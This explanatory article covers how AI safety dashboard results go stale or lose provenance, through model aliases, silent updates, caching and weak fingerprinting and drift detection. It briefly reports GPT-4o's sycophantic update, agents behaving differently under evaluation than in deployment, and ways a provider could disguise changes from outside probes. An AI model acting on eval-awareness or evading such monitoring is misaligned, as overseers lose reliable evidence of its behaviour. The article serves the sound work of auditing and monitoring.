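# Staleness and provenance of results on AI risk dashboards

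## What an AI risk dashboard shows and how a correct result can mislead

An AI risk dashboard is a page or internal screen that summarises safety test results or monitoring signals for AI systems. It condenses a lot of testing, often into a percentage, a letter grade or a coloured tile. Its readers include people who had no part in the testing, such as journalists, policy analysts, customers and auditors, and many of them will never look at any other evidence.

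The figure on a dashboard tile can be correct and still mislead. The test may have taken place and the arithmetic may be right, but if the system, the scoring method or the page has changed since, the figure may no longer describe the system in use. In other cases, the figure never came from a live measurement.

### Three kinds of dashboard

Dashboards differ in who runs the tests and who sees the results. A developer's results page reports on its own models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* collects the company's system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) and addenda for models it has since updated. An independent tracker is run by an outside body that gives many developers' models the same tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 78 model reports and uses 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. An internal monitoring screen shows an organisation's own staff what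 its systems are doing at work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal deployments among the company's methods, and a screen that summarised the resulting alerts would be a dashboard of this kind.

Some pages called risk dashboards fit none of these descriptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) gives probabilities of catastrophic events, which an ensemble of AI models forecasts afresh every week. The numbers are recent, but nobody tested a system's behaviour to get them. A date on the page shows only how recent a number is, so readers can't use it to judge whether the number measures anything.

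### From the test to the page

Producing a number on an AI risk dashboard takes several steps, and almost any of them can change while the rest stay the same. Most publishers show only the last step. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) describes every step behind its Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that grades 18 models on four kinds of large-scale risk.

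The route starts with a configured system, and a model's name identifies only part of it. The configuration is everything that shapes the tested behaviour: the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the system prompt (standing instructions that precede a user's message), tools, filters, settings and serving software. In some of the Index's tests, the pipeline supplies a system prompt of 500 to 1,000 words, which a second model wrote along with synthetic documents to accompany it. The score applies to the tested model under those instructions. A company that runs the same model with its own prompt and filters has a different configuration, so the score is at best indirect evidence about it. The weights behind a name can also change. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with a 3 October version, and by OpenAI's own figures the hallucination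 rate on a set of factual questions rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

The test is a set of inputs that someone gives to the configuration. The Index uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The model receives each item as published, then in altered forms that should preserve the harm in the request, then inside a simulated work situation with some pressure to finish the task. Results on the published wording do not count towards the final score because a model may have memorised public test items during training.

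A test of this sort mostly produces text, which a grader turns into a score. The grader may be code, a model or a person. The Index applies a benchmark's reference answer or fixed rule if it has one. Otherwise, two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, independently apply a written rubric. Graders therefore have versions of their own, and a new rubric can change a score even if the tested model's answers stay the same.

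The pipeline then writes its results to a tree of stored files, which the public page reads. The page is static, so opening or reloading it shows the stored results without running a test or querying any of the 18 models. This is a sensible way to build a website, but the files stay the same until someone runs the pipeline again, so the results may no longer describe the models if developers have changed them in the meantime.

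Aggregation reduces the many stored scores to one, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the answers. The Index, on which a higher score means a safer model, offers two rules. The average rule counts every scored condition, while the worst-case rule averages only the lowest score for each item. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B are practically tied on the average rule, at 72.42 and 72.35, but score 35.83 and 50.28 on the worst-case rule. A page that displayed only one column would be accurate either way, but readers would get quite different ideas of how the models compare depending on which column it showed.

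Visitors to the Index can also mix a model's general capability into its grade, on the reasoning that the risk from a model depends on its abilities as well as its behaviour. The formula is a weighted geometric mean:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a capability rating from an outside index published by the firm Artificial Analysis, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the visitor sets with a slider. At w = 0 only the safety score counts, and at w = 1 only capability does. Suppose, with made-up figures, that s is 80, c is 50 and w is 0.5. The combined score is the square root of 80 × (100 − 50), about 63. If a later edition of the capability index raises c to 60, the combined score drops to about 57, even though nobody has run a new safety test. When the safety score and the capability rating have different dates, a single date beside the combined score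 cannot be right for both.

Finally, the dashboard converts the score into one of fifteen letter grades, from F− to A+, and shows the reader that grade. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and then rate their own understanding of it. Twenty gave themselves a 4 or 5 out of 5 for knowing what the score represents, but only ten did for knowing what it does *not* represent. The sample is small and not random, and people are poor judges of their own comprehension, so the true figures could well be lower. Fifteen of the 21 were confident that they could find the benchmark sources, methodology and limitations, which suggests that access to the evidence is not enough for people to understand the limits of that evidence.

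A displayed number's lineage is the chain of steps that produced it from the raw test outputs. Anyone can retrace those steps on the Index because its code, data and results are public. If a page offers only a tile, the reader has to take them on trust.

### The dates a page can carry

Each stage in a result's route from test to reader has its own date, and a dashboard may display any of them. The test date is the day the system produced the answers. The grading date is the day a grader scored them, which may be much later and changes if someone scores the old answers again. The publication date is the day the result first became available to readers. The build date is the day software last assembled the page from its stored files. The viewing date is the day someone reads the page.

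Only the test date establishes what a result is evidence of. "Last updated", the label readers most often look for, may refer to any of the five dates. A careful publisher may use it for the test date. A database may use it for the date the record changed, so regrading old answers makes the result look new. A publishing system may use it for the latest edit, even if that edit only corrected a spelling mistake. A site generator can stamp every page with the build date even if no result has changed, and a badly written script can print today's date whenever a visitor opens the page. None of these practices requires dishonesty, since the programmer may have meant the date to describe the page, even though readers take it to describe the model.

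A single site can show several dates. Gray Swan's site puts a date beside each new model report, refers readers to the individual charts for the dates of measurement, and ends with a changelog entry of 2 December 2026. A promise of updates also does not establish how recent a result is. When OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025, it promised to update the page "periodically", which does not specify an interval, and described the contents as a "snapshot", according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*.

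A snapshot is a result or a model version fixed at one moment and not updated afterwards. Most of what dashboards contain fits this description. Emmerson and colleagues call their own results snapshots and warn that models, providers' safeguards, the interfaces programs use to reach the models, and outside capability estimates can all change after an evaluation.

Internal monitoring screens can also show stale results, even though their figures normally arrive all day. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, lists stale information and service interruption among the ways monitors fail. If the data feed behind a screen stops on Friday evening while the status is green, and the screen keeps displaying the last value it received, staff will still see a green status on Monday.

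### Staleness and provenance

The age of evidence is the time between the test that produced a result and the moment someone reads it. Staleness takes more judgement to determine than age. A result is stale if it is past its validity period (the time for which it may support a claim if no relevant change occurs) or if the tested configuration has since changed in a way that matters. If an organisation keeps a copy of a model's weights on its own machines and changes nothing around them, a test from last winter may still describe the system well. But if a developer replaced the model overnight with one that behaves differently, even yesterday's result is stale.

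Provenance is the record of who produced a result, when, on which configuration and by what method. An up-to-date result can lack it. For example, a test of the system now in use may have finished this morning, but if the result reached the dashboard as a bare number in a spreadsheet, nobody can show that it describes the system correctly, even though it does. A result can also have complete and accurate provenance, including the tester's signature, the exact model version, the prompts and the raw answers, and still be useless as a guide to the present system because the developer withdrew the tested model in the spring.

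A result can be current without having provenance, and it can be stale even when its provenance is complete. Provenance matters more to the reader, because a reader who has all of it can usually detect a stale result by comparing the recorded configuration with the one now running. Without provenance, the reader cannot tell a stale result from a current one, and a recent date on the page tends to make a stale result look current.

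Even a result that is current and fully documented may misstate how a system behaves in use, because the test may be a poor sample of that use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real deployment. All six models they studied did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's objective shifted its performance, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The test results erred on the side of caution in this case, making the models look less safe than they were, but one study of six models does not show that other tests err in the same direction. Recent dates and good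 records are necessary for relying on a dashboard, but they cannot correct for a test that measures the wrong thing.

### An invented tile

The following example is invented, and no real company, model or dashboard lies behind it. A tile on a developer's results page is green. It shows 3 harmful answers in 200 prompts, or 1.5%, and underneath are the words "updated 10 April". The history of the tile is this:

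| Date | Event | Does the tile show it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The developer runs the test | No |
| 20 March | The developer updates the model | No |
| 1 April | The developer revises the grader | No |
| 10 April | Software rebuilds the page | Yes, as "updated 10 April" |
| 12 April | The reader looks at the tile | No |

The tile correctly shows three in 200 as 1.5%. But the reader on 12 April has every reason to think the evidence is two days old, when it is 41 days old.

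The model update of 20 March is the biggest reason to doubt the result, because all 200 answers came from a version that users no longer get. The tile doesn't show what the update changed or how it affected safety. If the update changed how the model handles harmful requests, the result is stale, and the new version might even be safer. If it only changed the model's tone in small talk, the result may still stand.

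The grader's revision on 1 April also makes the result's provenance unclear. The count of three may come from the old grader, or the developer may have rescored the March answers with the new one. A stricter grader that flagged two more of the same answers would have raised the rate to 2.5% and might have changed the tile's colour. The only date on the tile is that of the 10 April rebuild, which added no evidence.

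Before relying on the tile, then, a reader must be able to answer these questions:

1. Which system did the developer test? The answer has to cover the model version, the system prompt, the tools and the filters, and say whether users still get that combination.
2. How old is the result, counting from the test and not from the page?
3. How did 200 answers become a count of three? This means knowing the grader, its version and what it treats as harmful.
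4. Is the figure a real measurement, or a sample value that a designer put there to show what a tile looks like?
5. Until when is the result valid, and what would end its validity sooner? *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) asks something similar of audits of deployed systems, which should state what is under monitoring, how often the checks run and what change should prompt a reassessment.
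6. Who can check the answers to the other five, apart from the developer who published the tile?

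## Establish which system was tested

A dashboard usually identifies the tested system by a model's name. The provider of a hosted model decides what runs under that name, so two people who use the same name may not get the same system. This applies whether they choose the name in an app or put it in a request to an API, the interface through which programs send prompts and receive answers.

*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software built on language models, distinguishes aliases from dated version names. The provider can point an alias such as "gpt-4o" at a newer version at any time, while a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is supposed to stay with one version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases, so an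 undated safety score for "deepseek-chat" could belong to any of the ten.

The same model can also run in different configurations. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not apply those filters. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, another host, does not.

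Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured how much behaviour can differ between systems with the same name. They had a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas hold 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT-4o, both in the chat app and through the API endpoint (the address for one model) that OpenAI provides for evaluating the app's model. Through the API, the model flattered the user, reinforced delusions and escalated at nearly twice the intensity seen in the app, and it referred the user to outside help one-fortieth as often. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations in each condition. The difference still matters because nearly all automated safety testing goes through an API, while most of the public uses an app.

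### When a safety claim is bound to a system

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) splits a safety claim into two assertions. The first is that some configuration behaved safely in a test, and the second is that people who now use the system's name reach that same configuration. A good test supports only the first assertion.

Let I be the set of identifiers, such as model names, and S the set of possible configurations. A *resolution* is a mapping

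r: I → S ∪ {⊥}

The function r maps each identifier to the configuration behind it, or to ⊥ if there is none, for instance because the provider has retired the model. The result can depend on the circumstances, so r(i; c) is the configuration that identifier i reaches in circumstance c, which may be a time, region, user or account type.

Let C be a range of circumstances, such as all customers during 2026. The identifier has *referential stability* over C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C. Ristea and Mavroudis write this as stable(r, i, C). Stability fails if the identifier leads to materially different configurations. A claim about i is *bound* for use in C if stable(r, i, C) holds and r(i) ≠ ⊥. Otherwise it is *unbound*.

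An unbound claim may still be true, and the testing behind it may have been excellent, but nobody can now tell from the name which system was tested. A claim can also be bound for one purpose and unbound for another. A score for an alias may be good enough for comparing models on the day of the test but useless to a customer who signs a contract six months later.

How many claims are bound depends on what "materially" means. Almost no claim about a hosted model is bound if every new server counts as a material difference. Many claims may be bound if only a change in safety behaviour counts, but someone has to measure that behaviour to find out.

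### GPT-4o, Grok and GPT-5

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April, and the model was called GPT-4o throughout. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

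Suppose a laboratory had tested GPT-4o for sycophancy on 20 April and published a good score. Within a week, the score no longer applied to the version many users had, and users had no way to tell which version they were using. After OpenAI reversed the change, the score still did not clearly apply, because OpenAI described the replacement as "an earlier version" and ChatGPT's GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch (Willison, 2025). The laboratory would have had to ask OpenAI whether the restored version was the one it had tested.

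The case of Grok, the chatbot that xAI supplies to the social network X, lasted longer. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. A bipartisan group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. The European Commission's press release *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (26 January 2026) announced a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok in the EU.

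By then X had already altered the system. It first restricted the image tool to paying subscribers and then changed its approach under pressure from European regulators, according to a press report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. A Commission official said that X's measures had not convinced the Commission. While the subscriber restriction applied, r(i; c) depended on the tester's account, so testers with free and paid accounts could have reached opposite conclusions about "Grok" on the same day. Ristea and Mavroudis add that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version X deployed to fix the problem. It is therefore unclear where an earlier safety result for Grok fits in the sequence of events that regulators are trying to reconstruct.

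OpenAI clearly documented which versions it tested when it replaced ChatGPT's default model in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists results for the old version, gpt-5-aug-15, and the new one, gpt-5-oct-3, in separate columns. OpenAI wrote new tests on mental health and emotional reliance for the October version and also ran them on the August version. The share of answers that stayed within its policies rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance. Because OpenAI used the same tests for both versions, readers can attribute the difference to the update rather than to easier questions. The table also shows that scores improved in twelve of the thirteen categories of disallowed content but fell slightly on extremism, from 0.933 to 0.925. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so none of these figures estimates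 how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar change from outside, without version labels. They ran conversations through the endpoint gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared them with results that the benchmark SpiralBench had collected from the same endpoint in mid-August. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and by October that ratio had roughly reversed. The GPT-4o endpoint scored much the same both times, so a change in the test probably doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's update of 3 October is the obvious candidate, but "early October" is too vague to show whether the conversations were run after it. A dashboard still displaying the August result would have wrongly shown the model as more harmful than helpful.

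### Dated version names

The simplest precaution is to test a dated version of the model, print its full name beside the result and request the model by that name in the product. This takes almost no effort at first, but an operator that stays on an old version later misses the safety improvements in newer ones, and must still switch when the provider retires it. Retirement dates also differ between hosts. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September.

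Publishers seldom take the precaution fully. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine used dated or otherwise versioned names, and seven published quantitative safety results. Only Anthropic identified the tested version by a fixed name that outsiders could call, and only in part, because some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest results from several internal versions. OpenAI's original GPT-5 system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match them to API names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the version answering their requests was the one in the safety report. One person scored the companies from public documents, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The results therefore describe what companies disclose, and their internal records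 may be better.

A dated name also doesn't guarantee that the configuration behind it stays the same. OpenAI's API has returned a field called system_fingerprint with each response, which OpenAI's documentation says identifies the backend configuration that served the request. Developers are supposed to treat a new value as a sign that the backend has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent one fixed prompt in batches of 100, from a single account, with the same settings every time and randomness set as low as the API allowed. Any variation in the field should therefore have come from OpenAI.

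| Model name | Type of name | Share of the most common value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 7.2% | 223 |

The dated names were somewhat more consistent than the aliases, but none came close to returning a single value. Someone who had stored one value with a test result and later checked it against the API would usually have found a mismatch. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field cannot serve as a stable reference.

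Ristea and Mavroudis found many configurations, but they did not score the answers for safety, so their data do not show that the models' safety behaviour changed. A new value in the field might come from new weights or equally from different serving software or hardware, and a provider that spreads its traffic over many groups of machines could produce dozens of values at once. OpenAI has not published exactly what the field covers.

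The field does seem to carry some information about the version. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 values with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, as expected if the alias pointed to that version, while the May and November 2024 versions shared none with any other name. But OpenAI has deprecated the field, and its newer API does not return it.

Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, uses a stronger identifier. It labels each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from the deployment's contents that changes if they change. Older deployments can still be called by their hashes. Someone who stored the hash at the time of the test can later check that the deployed files are exactly the ones tested.

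### Logged settings

A version name identifies only the model, so the tester has to log the rest of the configuration separately, including the sampling settings and output length limits, along with the host, region, account type and time. Software can do most of this automatically. The main difficulties are storing the logs, logging every run consistently, and handling any system prompt that a company regards as a trade secret.

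The log can contain only what the tester can see, and an outsider sees little of a hosted system. For the providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied, API responses did not reveal how the provider had routed a request, and outsiders could not inspect production system prompts. These hidden layers can change, as they did in three incidents in 2025 when users of X received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. Two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a faulty update. A tester who called Grok through the API and logged every setting would have had no record of these changes.

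Providers can also be unaware of which configuration handled a request. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company noticed. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Different configurations could have handled two identical requests sent in the same minute, and Anthropic's staff would not have known.

### Behavioural fingerprints

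An outsider who cannot see the configuration can still watch for changes in the output. Researchers have made this very cheap, mostly by asking the model for a single token, the word or word fragment it produces at each step.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible tokens before it picks one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. The method sends the letter "x", requests one token and stores the figures. They wobble from one request to the next even if nobody has changed anything, partly because other users' requests affect the arithmetic on shared hardware. The method therefore takes a batch of readings from each of two periods and compares the averages:

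S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here n is the number of different tokens in the readings, a_i is the average log probability of token i in the earlier batch, and b_i is its average in the later one. As a made-up example, suppose only two tokens appear, with averages of −0.2 and −1.8 in the earlier batch and −0.5 and −1.2 in the later one. The absolute differences are 0.3 and 0.6, so S is 0.45.

A permutation test shows whether 0.45 is more than noise. The program pools the readings, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new batches and calculates S for each split. If the system has not changed, the real split is equivalent to a random one, so its S should be typical of the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits whose S is at least as large as the real split's. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning (one small round of extra training).

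Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They used a stricter rule, comparing neighbouring windows of 24 readings and flagging a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. An open-weight model's published weights are fixed, but each host still chooses the precision, the software and sometimes the version. The high share of open-weight models also partly reflects the sample, because about four-fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly serve such models. Overall, there were 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, a rate that could help a publisher set a validity period.

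The changes remain "suspected" because no provider confirmed one. Of the four providers that the researchers are known to have asked, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method flagged no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. These included gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which the researchers followed from June to December 2025. Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 fingerprint values for the same endpoint the following spring. The two findings do not conflict, because the periods do not overlap, but they are consistent with the idea that a provider can make many backend changes without much effect on the output.

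At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks by this method cost about $0.14 per endpoint per year. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces B3IT, which needs only the text of the answer. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely first token. With the randomness setting at zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input the first token varies among the tied ones. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the first token stops varying.

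To find border inputs, the program sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. It samples each one 50 times as a reference, then takes three new samples at every check. So few samples can mislead, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three samples will agree a quarter of the time (2 × ½³) even if the model is unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues deal with this by averaging over several prompts and counting a change only if the new pattern lasts at least four days. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI publicly confirmed one of these in its changelog, which records that on 29 January it redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different and larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who kept using the old name would have received answers from a model with about twice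 as many parameters.

Hourly monitoring with B3IT would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. In a wider survey of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs on up to 78%. The method fails on services that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token is not visible.

Both methods detect that something has changed, but not what it was or whether it matters for safety. They may detect a hardware upgrade but miss a new content filter that acts only on requests about weapons, because the filter would not act on the letter "x". A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that makes this harder. It sends ordinary-looking prompts, one call for each, and checks whether the answers rank as they should among those of a trusted local copy.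 The test needs that copy, so it works only for open-weight models. An outsider's probes cannot prove the identity of a closed model if the provider is determined to disguise a change. Hardware attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement of what is running, would be a stronger safeguard.

For a dashboard, the timing of a behavioural fingerprint matters as much as the choice of method. A fingerprint only shows changes since the day it was taken, so the tester has to take it on the day of the safety test. If the safety test ran in March and monitoring began in May, steady readings in May and June don't show whether the system changed in April.

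### Repeated safety probes

The most direct check is to rerun a fixed set of safety questions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies building on hosted models do this for every update, with an automatic gate that blocks a new version if it falls below set safety and performance standards. The gate works if the company decides when to switch versions. If the provider changes the model behind an alias, the company is already using the new version when the test runs and can only find out about a failure afterwards.

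The same work mistakes a version change for a silent update. It cites a finding by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and describes this as happening without any version change. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared explicitly different versions. The fall shows that an update can greatly change a model's behaviour, but it is not evidence of a silent update.

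*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, offers a simple measure for comparing versions:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. D is the probability that the next version gives a different type. Suppose that, out of 200 requests, a new version refuses ten that the old one answered and answers ten that the old one refused. The refusal rate is unchanged, so a dashboard tile that shows only the rate would not change, but D is 0.10, and someone should read those twenty requests. D misses changes in content within one type of outcome, such as when both versions answer a medical question but only the new answer is dangerous.

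D also rises by chance, because a model's answers vary between runs. In the comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, the same version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions, depending on the case. A drift figure of 5% is hard to interpret unless the publisher has measured how much the figure varies when the system stays the same.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) builds that measurement into the test. One of his question sets tests whether a model declines chances to gain more resources or access than its task needs. It has 30 questions, each phrased six ways. A language model classifies the answers, and drift is the percentage-point difference between two models' shares of acceptable answers.

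The instrument begins with a null test. Each model answers every question twice with nothing changed, so the true difference is zero. Across 40 model set-ups, the 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two cases, the 5% expected by chance. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 points, and a publisher who did not know this might have reported such a gap as a decline in safety.

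Kaplan then calculates the smallest drift that the test would detect four times out of five, which is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the usual 5% significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection). For his 30 questions, this was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave acceptable answers and 6.5 to 11 points for models that varied more. For a set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a dashboard that repeats a test of that size and reports "no change" could easily have missed a ten-point rise in harmful answers. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

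If the test finds no significant change, Kaplan reports a bound on how much change there could still be. The bound is the smallest range centred on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. He tried this on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight reasoning model, after fine-tuning it on medical advice of which three-quarters was subtly harmful. It drifted by 1.2 points compared with the same model trained on correct advice, and the bound was ±3 points. This is more useful than reporting "no significant change", because readers can decide whether 3 points would matter to them.

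The bound applies only to the configuration tested. When Kaplan switched off the model's reasoning, the same weights scored 30 points below the comparison model. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a company could deploy the exact weights named on a dashboard with a different reasoning setting and have a problem that the test did not reveal. The tester should therefore record the reasoning setting and run the probes with reasoning on and off. Kaplan used two small open models and caused the drift deliberately, so it is not yet known how well his instrument would detect the updates that commercial providers make.

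Probing a commercial model also costs much more than asking for one token, because each answer must be long enough to grade. The provider's terms may not allow it either. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample restricted benchmarking, either outright or through clauses about competing products that could plausibly cover it. Cohere, which ranked second by points on their transparency scorecard, explicitly prohibited benchmarking in its terms.

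## Work out how old the displayed result is

Researchers who study sensors, connected vehicles and other systems that send status updates have a formula for the age of evidence, which they call the *age of information*. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, write it as

age = t − u(t)

Here t is the moment someone reads the page, and u(t) is the time of the newest measurement shown at that moment. For the invented tile, t is 12 April and u(t) is 2 March, which gives the 41 days.

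Finding u(t) is the hard part because several layers of software lie between the model and the reader. Any of them can substitute a stored value for a new one and give it a recent date.

### How the age rises and falls

Suppose a test runs at a regular interval T, and each result takes a time D to reach the page. A new result is already D old when it appears. It then ages by one day per day until the next result replaces it, T later, so the age just before each replacement is

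peak age = T + D

The age climbs steadily from D to T + D and then drops back, so its average over time is halfway between the two:

average age = T/2 + D

A weekly test whose results take two days to reach the page has a peak age of 9 days and an average age of 5.5 days. Costa, Codreanu and Ephremides proposed peak age as a separate measure in *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (2015). A freshness guarantee (a published limit on the age of evidence) depends on the peak. This page would break a seven-day limit for two days of every week, even though its average age is below the limit.

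Irregular testing raises the average age. If D is zero, a test every seven days gives an average age of 3.5 days. Alternating gaps of 1 day and 13 days give the same number of tests but an average age of about 6.1 days, because a reader is far more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one.

Testing more often can make the displayed result older. Suppose a team runs a test every day, but its human graders need two days for each run and grade the runs in order, so the queue keeps growing. On day 30 the graders finish the run from day 14, which is 16 days old by then. If the team tested every second day, no queue would form and the evidence would never be more than four days old. Yates and colleagues describe the same effect in networks, where a sender that transmits as fast as possible can leave the receiver with older information because the updates wait in a queue.

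### Stored model answers

The layer closest to the model is the test software, which can store each answer and reuse it when the same question comes up again. This saves the time and cost of calling the model, but it hides how old the answers are. A new run has today's date and a complete set of scores even if the model answered none of the questions today.

The Systemic Risk Index runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's test framework. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, Inspect stores answers only if the user turns the cache on. Stored answers expire after one week by default, but the user can choose another period, such as three hours or three months, or set the expiry to "None" to keep them forever.

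Inspect reuses an answer if the new request matches the old one in its model name, server address, messages, generation settings and tools. Anything else can change without causing a new call to the model, including the provider's filters and hidden prompts, and the model version if the tester uses an alias. For example, after an update, a request for "gpt-5.5" still matches last week's, so Inspect returns the old version's answer. UK AISI recommends a dated name so that each new version has a new name and Inspect has to call the model.

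Inspect also stores a separate answer for each repeat of a question, but the user can switch this off. A test that asks each question ten times to see how much the answers vary could then get the same stored answer ten times, which would make the model look perfectly consistent.

Other frameworks have different defaults. LatticeFlow AI's *Caching* describes AI GO!, a framework that automatically stores the results of whole tasks. Its default policy, "reuse", takes earlier results where they exist. The alternative, "update", ignores them and stores the new ones. With default settings, a user will therefore get new answers from Inspect, but AI GO! may return old results.

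A framework can match stored answers to questions much more loosely than Inspect does. According to older documentation, LMMS-Eval, which tests models that handle images and video as well as text, matches them by task name and question number. If someone rewords question 12 and keeps its number, the software could score the old answer against the new wording. On a second run, LMMS-Eval calls the model only for questions that have no stored answer, so one score can combine answers from different weeks. For such a score, defining u(t) as the time of the *newest* measurement makes the result look too recent, so the publisher should also give the date of the oldest answer.

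Answers can also come from a cache that the tester didn't set up. Some companies send all their model traffic through a gateway, a service that sits between their programs and the model providers. Cloudflare's *Caching* explains that AI Gateway returns stored responses to identical requests when caching is enabled. A tester could turn off every cache in the test software and still get last week's answers from the gateway.

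Stored answers are especially harmful to tests for silent changes in a model. If a company reruns its safety questions to check for changes and the software reuses the earlier answers, the measured change will be exactly zero. The hourly fingerprint that Chauvin and colleagues take with the letter "x" would fail in the same way behind a caching gateway. Identical log probabilities would be a clue, though, because those from a live model vary slightly.

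The provider's usage record is the best way to detect reused answers, since a stored answer doesn't appear in it. If a run contains 200 answers, each needing one request, and the record shows only 40 requests that day, at least 160 answers came from storage. A long test that finishes in a few seconds is also suspicious. An outsider with access to the raw answers can compare two runs. If the settings allow randomness and every long answer is identical, the second run probably reused answers from the first.

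One kind of cache, the prompt cache, doesn't affect the age of a result. Providers often store the processed opening of a long prompt to avoid processing it again, but the model still writes a new answer each time. In an example from UK AISI, the usage report shows 11,442 input tokens read from the provider's cache and 509 output tokens, all of them new.

### Result files, scheduled jobs and page builds

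After grading, the software saves the scores in files that later steps read. This lets a publisher change the page's layout without testing every model again. But if a new run crashes, the previous file may stay in place, and the page will build from it without any error. The file's date is a poor guide to the age of the scores, because copying an old file to another server can change its date to the day of the copy. The timestamps on individual answers inside the file are more reliable, if the test software recorded them.

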